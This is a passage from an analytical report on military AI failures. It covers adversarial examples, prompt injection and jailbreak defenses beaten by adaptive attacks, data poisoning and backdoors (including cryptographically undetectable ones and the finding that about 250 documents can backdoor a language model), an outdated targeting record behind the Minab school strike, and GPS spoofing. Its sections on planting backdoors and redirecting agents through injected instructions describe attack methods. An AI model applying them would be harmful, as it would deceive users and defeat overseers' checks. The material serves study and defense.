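Ford and colleagues explain why errors are so close, but not what the crafted changes contain. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them contain real information. Call any number that a model could compute from a picture a feature f(x), and let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

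E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Some features are useful but fragile. If army paint leaves a faint texture in photographs, for example, the texture helps a model recognize army trucks, but an enemy could imitate or erase it with tiny changes. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are fragile.

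To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10 until an ordinary model gave each one a wrong label. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog until the model classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They then trained a new model on these pictures, which look mislabeled to a person. The new model still correctly classified 63.3 percent of unaltered photographs when the experimenters had chosen the wrong labels at random, and 43.7 percent when they had given every photograph in a class the same wrong label, which made the visible shapes actively misleading. Normal training gives 95.3 percent, and guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. The new model could only have learned to recognize real cats from the tiny changes.

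On this account, a fooled model has done what its training rewarded, and the fault is that people wanted it to rely on things they can see. The problem might then be one of specification under the test Leike and colleagues use for gridworlds, although they list adversaries under robustness.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the account does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use real features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of trained parameters. The difference probably matters to an enemy, because separate models tend to learn the same fragile features and insurgents could look for them in a model of their own. To find a blind spot specific to Elendil, they would need Elendil's parameters or many chances to test it.

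### Photographs that nobody altered

A model can also fail badly on pictures that no one has altered. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such pictures from photo-sharing websites. They downloaded many pictures of each kind of object, discarded every one that a common network, ResNet-50, recognized, and kept clear pictures from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, and the ResNet-50 filter left 8,925. A program that selected for variety reduced these to 1,452, from which people chose 80.

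A different network, DenseNet-121, then recognized only about 2 percent of the final collection, although such networks usually score at least 90 percent on ordinary pictures of the same objects. The graduate students who checked the pictures scored about 90 percent. Many errors came from the surroundings, because networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In pictures of one swimming alligator, the answer changed between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

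Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately selected failures, so the 2 percent figure does not estimate how often a network fails in use. About 11 percent of the downloaded dragonfly pictures passed the filter, which gives a rough idea of how common failures were, though some of those pictures probably had wrong labels or showed other things as well. The collection does establish that different networks share weaknesses that ordinary scenes can expose.

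In *Our Future Lies in Making AI Robust and Verifiable* (2019), Tarraf argues that adversarial examples are symptoms of brittle algorithms and not evidence of "particularly clever 'adversarial' intent". Tarraf, then a scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote the article for the national security magazine *War on the Rocks* in response to a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It describes an altered image of a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle, and the familiar case of the stop sign. One adversarial example often fools many models, and attackers can succeed without knowing how a model works inside. Tarraf recommends treating a model like any other safety-critical machine, by designing it so that small changes in its input do not cause large changes in its output and verifying that it behaves that way.

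Tarraf's evidence supports the claim about cleverness but shows little about intent, because somebody still had to alter the turtle. A lock that opens with any key is defective, but a person who uses that defect to rob the house is still a burglar. The same two facts that make adversarial examples look like a general defect also make them easier to use as weapons.

### Which fixes help against both

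If noise and attacks exploit one defect, a repair for one should help with the other. Researchers have tried several.

| Fix | Small deliberate changes | Random noise | Fog, low contrast or unusual photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise no larger than the attack (Goodfellow and colleagues) | No real help | Not reported | Not reported |
| Training on much larger noise (Ford and colleagues) | Some help | Large help | Worse in fog and low contrast |
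| Adversarial training (Ford and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues) | Largest help | Helps | Worse in fog and low contrast; slightly worse on unusual photographs |
| Filters that only hide errors from attack programs (Ford and colleagues) | No real help | No help | Not reported |
| Larger networks (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Some help | Some help | Some help on unusual photographs |

In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. Training on random changes of the same size left the rate between 86.2 and 90.4 percent. The truck detector example suggests this is because random changes that small barely affect the score, so a model learns almost nothing from them. Ford and colleagues trained with noise much larger than the attacks, which also made their models moderately more resistant to attack. Adversarial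 training also made their CIFAR-10 model better at classifying noisy and blurred pictures.

They also examined several defenses that other researchers had already broken, such as compressing or randomly resizing a picture before the model sees it. These defenses made errors harder for attack programs to find but did not remove them. None improved accuracy on noisy images, so a simple noise test would have revealed their weakness. This overlap between weakness to noise and weakness to attack is a reason to study the two together, although DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, left noise robustness out of GARD, its program on defending AI against deception.

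The single-defect theory fits the results much less well outside random noise. On pictures with severely altered contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 55.3 percent accurate, compared with 85.7 percent for the ordinary one. Training on noise raised an ImageNet model's accuracy on noisy pictures from 40.3 to 67.5 percent but lowered its accuracy on foggy ones from 60 to 54 percent. In Hendrycks and colleagues' collection, adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's score from 2.17 to 1.68 percent. Even within noise there was an exception, a handwritten-digit model that adversarial training made more resistant to small attacks but no better at reading noisy digits.

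Better networks helped more with unusual photographs. Pretraining ResNet-50 on about ten times as many pictures raised its score to 11.4 percent. The best of the newer designs that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a vision transformer, reached 28.2 percent. These figures date from 2021 or earlier. Of the fixes in the table, only larger networks seem to help with all three problems, and they are far from solving any of them.

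Some measures help only against enemies. A contractor can guard the model's parameters or limit how often outsiders may test it, but neither step makes the model more accurate in fog. Even against enemies, these measures have limited value, given how well Biggio and colleagues' substitute detectors worked.

The evidence supports Ford and colleagues on random noise and small crafted changes, which seem to expose much the same weakness. It does not support extending their view to every unusual input. For example, an office that buys protection against attacks could end up with a drone that performs worse in fog.

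### Defenses in 2025 and 2026

Vision models are still far from immune to adversarial examples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with models that had no such training. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, from a list that runs only to 2024, correctly classified 93.6 percent of ordinary pictures and 75.3 percent of attacked ones when the attack could change each color value by up to about 3 percent of its range. The best model without adversarial training scores 99.5 percent on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, with changes half as large, 30 robust models averaged 73.1 percent on ordinary pictures and 46.7 percent under attack. On ordinary pictures, they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than models of the same design without adversarial training.

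A rough calculation shows how much those 8.5 points matter. If a model without the training gets every attacked picture wrong, then on the ImageNet averages the trained model makes fewer errors overall only when enemies have altered more than about 15 percent of the pictures it sees. This count treats all errors as equally harmful, although an enemy would choose the pictures where a mistake does the most harm. Still, whether to use the defense depends on how often enemies attack, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

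Adversarial training may also fail to make models rely on the features people use. Ilyas and colleagues' account offers some hope that it would, because if the training removes fragile features, those that remain might be the ones people use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examined four robust models and 17 more from the same leaderboard, argues in its title that robust models do not necessarily categorize things as people do.

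Chatbots that accept pictures have the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attacked the images given to two openly available models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both answered questions less accurately. Llama's accuracy fell less, particularly under stronger attacks, but it started lower. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared image encoders, the parts that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. Under the strongest attack, a system with an ordinary encoder scored zero, while systems with adversarially trained encoders kept part of their performance. Neither study covers the most capable models of late 2026.

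Language model agents face a related attack through text. In prompt injection, somebody hides hostile instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. In a jailbreak, users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, treats both as the same kind of problem as adversarial examples.

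Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against one or the other. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and defeated most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time. Two of the defenses are meant to keep an agent focused on its user's task. A fixed list of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Like the noise on Alice's line in Lin and colleagues' analogy, a fixed list stays the same when the defense changes.

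People are still better than programs at attacking language models. Experts regularly find attacks that programs miss, and in a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues set. With image models, simple attack programs broke defenses far more reliably than any human could.

A prompt injection looks more like a weapon than a painted roof, since it is a written order. But the same failure could happen without an enemy. Suppose a maintenance manual tells technicians to erase a drive before installing new software. An agent asked only to summarize the manual might erase the drive. Engineers could count such mistakes, but they could not easily use the count to predict attacks, because Ford and colleagues' formula needs a distance between inputs, and two sentences that differ by one word can mean opposite things. An agent that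 handles ordinary manuals well may still follow one written to mislead it.

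## Can poisoned data be told apart from bad data?

Data poisoning damages a model during training, whereas adversarial examples and prompt injections mislead a finished model. Large training sets nearly always contain mistakes, so an engineer who finds bad examples in one has to ask whether somebody put them there on purpose.

### A truck detector with a hidden rule

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, distinguish two common poisoning techniques. In label flipping, an attacker changes the labels on training examples so that the model learns the wrong boundaries between classes. In the other, the attacker adds examples containing a trigger, creating a backdoor that stays inactive until the trigger appears.

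Suppose a truck detector learns from 1,000 drone pictures, 500 of army trucks and 500 of farm trucks. It uses only the truck's shape and whether the roof has a red square. For each combination, it computes the share of training pictures labeled "military", and it classifies a truck as "military" if that share is above half.

An enemy who wants the detector to miss army trucks relabels 100 of the 500 army truck pictures "farm". The share labeled correctly falls from 100 to 80 percent, so the detector's answer does not change. The enemy would have to relabel at least 250 to change it. The detector would then miss every army truck, and even a short test with correctly labeled pictures would reveal the problem. Real models lose accuracy more gradually, but a test can still measure the loss.

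A backdoor takes much less work. The enemy adds a red square to 10 of the army trucks and labels only those 10 "farm".

| Training pictures | Labeled "military" | Detector's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Army truck, plain roof | 490 of 490 | Military |
| Army truck, red square | 0 of 10 | Farm |
| Farm truck, plain roof | 0 of 500 | Farm |

The detector is right about every ordinary truck, so it passes any test that lacks red squares. The enemy can now paint red squares on its own trucks and drive past the drone. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted the same kind of trigger in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by putting a red square in 1 percent of the training pictures and giving them all the same label. By their definition, a backdoor's trigger must change the model's answers, while performance on ordinary inputs must stay about the same.

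The same training set could also arise without an enemy. The army might sell ten old trucks to a farm cooperative that paints a red square on each roof, and a contractor might photograph them and correctly label them "farm". The resulting detector could be identical to the poisoned one, and an enemy who noticed the pattern could exploit it in the same way. Somebody would have to find out where the ten pictures came from to tell the two cases apart, because studying the pictures or the detector would not reveal the difference.

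### Why a trigger looks like any other pattern

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this difficulty is general, because no one can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

To support the argument, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model toward "cat". A person who checked the training set would find correctly labeled cats in hats. In another example, they left the training set unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was still enough to make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers did the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

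This argument depends on the lack of a good mathematical description of what natural pictures look like. Without one, a detector has no agreed standard of normality to compare a suspicious pattern with. Existing defenses rely on assumed standards, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each assumption can fail. This does not prove that every trigger escapes every detector.

| What the defense assumes | When it fails |
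|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones inside the model | The attacker knows the defense and makes them blend in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data | The attacker labels the poisoned examples correctly |
| Common features alone are enough for good accuracy | The task depends on rare features, as many real tasks do |

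Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when its training set contains k other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is what one more example adds:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

In the truck example, performance is 1 if the detector reproduces a picture's label and 0 otherwise. If the training set has no red squares, the detector classifies by shape and outputs "military" for an army truck with a red square, so g(0) = 0. After training on one such picture labeled "farm", it outputs "farm", so g(1) = 1 and s(0) = 1, the highest possible value. Adding a 491st plain army truck to the training set does not improve performance.

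Khaddaj and colleagues' algorithm removes the training examples that carry the strongest feature, and it worked against a variety of standard attacks. But it would also remove the cooperative's trucks. Khaddaj and colleagues note that pictures of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, which makes the breed a strong feature too. They defend their assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature by pointing out that any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger. That is a good reason for an engineer to worry about both, but it doesn't help an investigator decide whether an enemy was involved.

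### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A malicious trainer can hide a backdoor much better than someone who only uploads pictures. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes two ways a trainer can do this with cryptographic tools.

The first uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. The trainer starts with an honest model h and delivers a modified version h′:

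h′(x) = the trainer's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature; otherwise h(x).

Testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find an input on which h and h′ differ. But they might notice the signature check if they could read the model's program.

The second method withstands even that inspection, but it works only with particular learning algorithms. In these, the trainer draws a large set of random measurements of the input, and training sets the weight of each. A malicious trainer can use the prescribed algorithm and data but tamper with the random draws. An inspector with the complete model and all its training data still cannot find the backdoor.

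Both results rest on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. The second is a proof of concept and does not show that anyone could do the same to the large networks now in use. Neither covers an outsider who can only corrupt the data. The results mean that a military buyer who does not trust a contractor cannot rely on a clean inspection to establish that the contractor's model is safe.

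Also unlike the red square, these backdoors have no accidental counterpart. Carelessness does not produce a working signature check, so finding one would show that someone planted the backdoor deliberately.

### What TrojAI found

In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started TrojAI, a program that spent several years trying to detect backdoors. Testers at NIST and elsewhere trained many models and planted backdoors in some, and competing teams built detectors to identify the tampered ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

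Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector has similar models to learn from, but the signs of a backdoor are fainter in large models. Trigger inversion works backward from the model's answers to find a pattern that would activate a backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models.

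Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models, where a trigger might be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Attempts to remove a backdoor may also leave parts of it in place.

Trigger inversion can also find patterns that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reported such triggers, including some that made a model classify every picture of a cat as a bird. In nine of the first twelve TrojAI rounds, between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In some rounds, these models had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. Protection against adversarial examples may therefore make a clean model look sabotaged, though Reese and colleagues did not establish that it was the cause.

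Reese and colleagues then tried to measure how dangerous the accidental patterns were. They used a program to design patches that would cause errors in models that read traffic signs. In the tampered models, the program often rediscovered the planted triggers. Apart from those cases, clean and tampered models were about equally vulnerable, and the patches were less reliable than planted triggers, which nearly always worked. The researchers conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack.

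This conclusion is uncertain because a trigger's reliability is poor evidence of whether an attacker planted it. The cats classified as birds show that an accidental trigger can be perfectly reliable, at least for one pair of classes. An attacker can also choose to plant an unreliable trigger. Reese and colleagues tested this with language models whose triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time. Four detectors that had identified stronger backdoors perfectly gave mixed results on these models, and the worst did little better than guessing. However, the test covered only 12 tampered models, and detectors in an earlier round did well on weak backdoors.

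In one of Reese and colleagues' examples, a program that sorts aerial pictures, the kind a targeting system might use, learns that schools usually have a soccer field and military bases usually don't. It then mistakes a base with a soccer field for a school. Nobody has attacked the program, but an enemy who learned of the weakness could build a soccer field on a base. Reese and colleagues also trained a model on satellite pictures and compared its error rates at different times of day. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at other hours by about 14 times what chance would typically produce. Low sun might be the reason, but they did not test that.

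The program never settled on a name for such patterns. In one section of their report, Reese and colleagues write "natural vulnerability" rather than "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate. In the next section, on language models, they classify by mechanism instead of intent, and natural trojans are one of two types of trojan.

### How much poison a language model needs

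*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents a poisoner needs stays nearly the same as the training data grows. Researchers had usually assumed that a poisoner must control some percentage of the data, which would protect large language models because a fixed percentage of a huge collection is a huge number of documents. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

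The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. If the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest collection would have needed about 10,800 for the largest. Smaller experiments varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and when the poison appeared during training. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

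The result has limits. The main experiments used a trigger phrase that made the model produce gibberish, which is easier to measure than a subtle falsehood about a target but less useful to an enemy. The largest model was small by current standards. Developers also train their models further before release, which may weaken a backdoor. An earlier study that Reese and colleagues review found that three of four kinds of poisoning survived such training when the poison made up 0.1 percent of the original data. The fourth, meant to make models break their safety rules, was less persistent.

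If a few hundred consistent documents are enough to change a model's behavior, accidental errors may matter more too. A military language model might be trained on 250 copies of a maintenance manual with an outdated instruction. Souly and colleagues did not test ordinary errors, and a rare trigger phrase is easier to learn than an error that other documents contradict. But an error may still cause harm even if it appears in only a small share of the data.

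### An outdated record in Minab

In the worst recent case of bad data in a military system, apparently nobody had poisoned the data. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Other counts reach about 180.

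It is well established that a US missile struck the school. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, interviews and human rights reports, and a US official told its reporters that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. Accounts of how the school became a target come mainly from unnamed officials.

The building once belonged to a neighboring military base and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labeled the building military. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used those records to set the coordinates without checking them against recent images, according to the law and security journal Just Security.

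The military had chances to catch the error. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. Three sources told CNN that the military's targeting software displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

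AI's role is in dispute. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Palantir's Maven system combined radar, satellite pictures and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield and proposed ways to strike. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on Palantir's AI was among a series of preventable failures, Torpey reports. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and a commentary in Lawfare blames the way the Pentagon selects targets, with or without AI.

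These accounts are partly compatible, because software that presents an old record quickly and neatly can work as designed and still make people less likely to question the record.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. The head of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had not yet ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. By October, officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). The report was still unreleased on November 26, according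 to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

In these accounts, the error was in an outdated record that people and software consulted when they chose targets. None describes a model trained on bad data. An enemy with access to the database could have produced the same entry by relabeling a school as a barracks, and investigators would then have found the same coordinates and the same ignored warnings.

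### Which safeguards catch both

Smith and Ingram recommend checksums and digital signatures, which can show that nobody has altered a file since its supplier signed it. These safeguards would not have helped in Minab, because the record was apparently authentic and unaltered. Signatures also do not detect poison that entered the data before the supplier signed it.

Age checks have the opposite weakness. A rule that flags any record older than a year would have caught the Minab entry, but an enemy who plants false data can give it a recent date.

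Provenance records, which show who supplied each item, when and how, help with both problems. They cannot show that an item is wrong, but once somebody finds one bad picture, engineers can remove every other picture from the same source, whether the supplier was hostile or careless. In the truck example, only provenance distinguishes the enemy's ten pictures from the cooperative's.

Somebody still has to find the first bad item. If an auditor rechecks 100 of the 1,000 truck pictures at random, the chance of drawing at least one of the ten with red squares is about 65 percent. The chance is far lower with a language model's training data. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest collection in Souly and colleagues' study holds about 260 million of them, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Random audits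 make sense for a small military data set but not for text from the open web.

Controls on training can limit the damage even if nobody finds the bad items. Khaddaj and colleagues discuss a method by Levine and Feizi that trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. Suppose 25 models vote on a picture, and 20 answer "military" and 5 answer "farm". Each training picture belongs to only one part, so a bad one can change at most one vote. Seven bad pictures would at worst leave the vote at 13 to 12, and the answer would stand whether they came from an enemy or a tired contractor. Ten, as in the truck example, could be enough to overturn it. The method also suppresses rare but good data. If only three pictures show an unusual kind of ambulance, at most three models will have trained on one, and the other 22 can outvote them.

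Engineers can also retrain a model without one supplier's data and compare the answers. If they left out the ten pictures with red squares, the detector would again label army trucks with that mark "military". They would then know that its answer had depended on one source, which they could investigate. This method takes one training run per supplier, which is practical for a small truck detector but not for a large language model.

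The best chance of catching both accidental and planted errors when a record is used is to compare it with a recent, independent source. Satellite images of the Minab site showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor, so comparing them with older images could have exposed the outdated label. It could also have exposed a planted label, unless the enemy had corrupted the images too. But an on-screen warning is not enough if officers can dismiss it, as they reportedly did before the strike. The software would have to withhold the target until someone had looked at a recent image. This would slow down Maven, which the military bought for its speed. Semafor credits it with reducing hours or days of planning to minutes.

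## When a sensor is spoofed, is what follows an accident?

A recent satellite image can expose an outdated record only if the software can identify which place the image shows. Ships, aircraft and drones mostly get their position from satellite-navigation signals, which an enemy can imitate or drown out.

### How a false signal moves a drone

A GPS or similar receiver turns the travel time of each satellite's signal into a distance. For a satellite at a known position s_i, that distance is

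r_i = |s_i − p| + c·b,

where p is the receiver's own position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

A spoofer gives the imitation signals false timing. Delaying all of them equally would only change b, but delaying one by 10 microseconds relative to the rest changes one measured distance by about 3 kilometers. A spoofer who chooses the delays well can make the receiver report almost any position.

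Suppose a drone is flying north through Russia, 5 kilometers east of the Estonian border, and false signals make its receiver show a position 10 kilometers east of the true one. The autopilot steers west until the receiver shows the drone back on its planned route. The drone is now 5 kilometers inside Estonia, although its motor, autopilot and software have all worked as designed.

Jamming is cruder than spoofing, since a transmitter simply overwhelms the satellites' weak signals with noise, and the receiver usually reports no position. A drone can still navigate by inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and turns, but their errors accumulate. An acceleration error of one millimeter per second squared can put the drone more than a kilometer off course within half an hour.

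Decoys and adversarial examples leave the signal intact. An inflatable tank is a real object that looks like another, and it may fool a person as easily as a program. The painted school bus in Arnold and Toner's scenario is a real bus, and the error occurs only when the model processes the image.

| Method | What goes wrong | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The sensor receives a false signal | A sensor that does not use that signal |
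| Jamming | The sensor loses the true signal | Usually the receiver itself |
| Decoy | A real object imitates another | A closer look, or a heat sensor |
| Adversarial example | The model misreads a real scene | A person who looks at the picture, or a better model |

Spoofing is harder to blame on the software than an adversarial example is, because a better way of solving the equations would not help a receiver whose signal arrival times are false. The designers may still be at fault. If the reported position jumps 10 kilometers in a second while the inertial sensors record steady flight, a well-designed drone should stop relying on its receiver.

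### Two tankers near the Strait of Hormuz

Anyone who jams or spoofs a signal over a wide area has little control over who else receives it. Just after midnight on June 17, 2025, off the coast of the United Arab Emirates, the tanker Front Eagle turned right and hit the Adalynn, an empty tanker bound for the Suez Canal. The Front Eagle was carrying 2 million barrels of Iraqi crude oil. Both ships caught fire, and the Emirati coast guard evacuated 24 people. *Two Oil Tankers Collide and Catch Fire Near Strait of Hormuz* (El Dahan and Jacobsen, 2025) reported no injuries and no spill. Two days later, Greenpeace said satellite images showed an oil plume covering up to about 1,500 hectares, according to Levin (2025) of the Associated Press.

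Iran and Israel had been firing missiles at each other since the previous Friday, and interference had disrupted navigation in the area. A US-led naval coalition had received reports of interference coming from near Bandar Abbas, an Iranian port. The location points to Iran but doesn't establish who ran the transmitters or what they were for. Iran did not comment.

Sources disagree about whether the interference contributed to the collision. Windward, which sells ship-tracking analysis, argued in *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* that the case pointed to a growing threat to shipping. According to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding*, somebody was interfering with GPS in the area at the time. But Lloyd's List dated a disturbance in the Front Eagle's tracking signal to June 15, more than 24 hours before the crash.

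The official accounts played down any link. The UAE's energy ministry said one of the ships had probably misjudged its navigation, and it did not mention interference as a cause, according to Reuters' *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). FreightWaves' *'Dark fleet' tanker collision sparks fire near Strait of Hormuz* reported that a British maritime monitor saw no evidence that hostile activity had caused the collision. The monitoring service TankerTrackers also found no sign of electronic warfare from the known Iranian sources, according to Invezz's *Navigational error blamed for two oil tanker crash near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). Frontline, which owns the Front Eagle, promised a full investigation into the cause in the same statement that ruled out the regional conflict.

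Much of the public evidence comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their own positions. Those positions normally come from satellite navigation, so interference can corrupt the record investigators use to look for its effects. Radar recordings and the data recorders on the two bridges would be better evidence.

A navigation error is the better-supported explanation, because a crew can see a nearby tanker on radar or through a window even if GPS fails. Interference could still have contributed by giving a false position that helped cause a misjudgment. If it did, somebody jammed or spoofed a signal on purpose, probably to protect something from missiles or drones, and two merchant ships that nobody had targeted caught fire. The collision would then be an accident, even though the interference that contributed to it was an attack on somebody's navigation.

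### A jamming exercise in New Mexico

A deliberate act can also interfere with navigation when no enemy is involved. On May 14, 2026, a small medical plane crashed before dawn in the Capitan Mountains of New Mexico, killing four people and starting a wildfire that burned for weeks. Citing investigators' preliminary findings, Funk (2026) reported in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that the plane's GPS had malfunctioned because the US military was jamming the signal throughout the area.

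The pilots had been warned to expect jamming, and experts told Funk that the pilots should have been able to land by sight or with ground-based navigation. The National Transportation Safety Board will not name a cause until its final report, due in 2027. *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in August the board was still examining whether the jamming exercise had contributed.

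The investigators know who interfered, roughly when and why, and the government that ran the transmitters is also investigating the crash. They still need more than a year to decide whether the jamming caused it. A foreign government that suspects an attack usually has less evidence and less time.

If the jamming did cause the crash, the crash was a mishap in the US military's sense, because nobody intended the deaths. If an enemy had sent the same signal to bring down aircraft, the crash would have been an attack.

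### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland

The question of intent became a diplomatic problem in 2026, when Ukrainian drones sent against Russian oil ports began coming down in NATO countries. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that on March 25 one hit a chimney at the Auvere power plant in Estonia and another crashed in Latvia, and that on March 29 two came down in Finland. On May 7 a drone struck an empty oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia. Within a week, the country's defense minister and prime minister resigned amid criticism that the drones had flown so far into Latvia unimpeded.

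The Daily Herald reported in May that there had been no recent deaths or injuries, but the incursions continued. NATO scrambled jets on the night before November 11 after at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). By December, Estonia had counted drones entering its airspace 39 times, on 12 days, and six had fallen on its territory (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*).

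There are at least four explanations for a Ukrainian drone in an Estonian field, and each would make it a different kind of event:

- Somebody in Ukraine entered the wrong route, or the equipment failed. Nobody attacked anyone's navigation.
- Russia jammed or spoofed the drone to protect a port, and it drifted into Estonia. Russia interfered deliberately but did not intend the result.
- Russia steered the drone into Estonia on purpose. Estonia was then the victim of an attack with a Ukrainian weapon.
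- Ukraine chose the route with Estonia's permission, as Russia maintains.

Ukraine's account moved from the second explanation to the third. In March its foreign ministry spokesperson, Heorhii Tykhyi, apologized and said that Russian electronic warfare had pushed drones off course "in some cases", according to European Pravda's *Ukraine apologises for drones entering Baltic states' airspace* (2026). In May Tykhyi apologized again but said that Moscow was redirecting the drones "on purpose", RBC-Ukraine reported. Evidence of false signals would support either claim, but the May claim is much stronger and also requires evidence that somebody chose where the drones would go.

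Outside analysts have mostly been more cautious. In *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), the Polish think tank OSW wrote that electronic warfare had "likely" diverted the first drones. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung attributed the drift to Russian defensive measures, saying that Russia has too few conventional air defenses for the number of incoming drones and relies heavily on jamming and spoofing.

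The Baltic governments did not all describe the events the same way. Latvia blamed Russian electronic warfare for one drone that NATO shot down, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia's electronic warfare sent it there*. The article also reported that two Estonian ministers had told Ukraine in May to control its drones better. In December Estonia's new defense minister, Martin Herem, listed both route-setting errors and electronic or physical interference by Russian air defenses as possible causes. Ukraine had told Estonia that it did not choose routes through Estonian airspace, and Herem said the surviving drone parts gave no evidence to the contrary.

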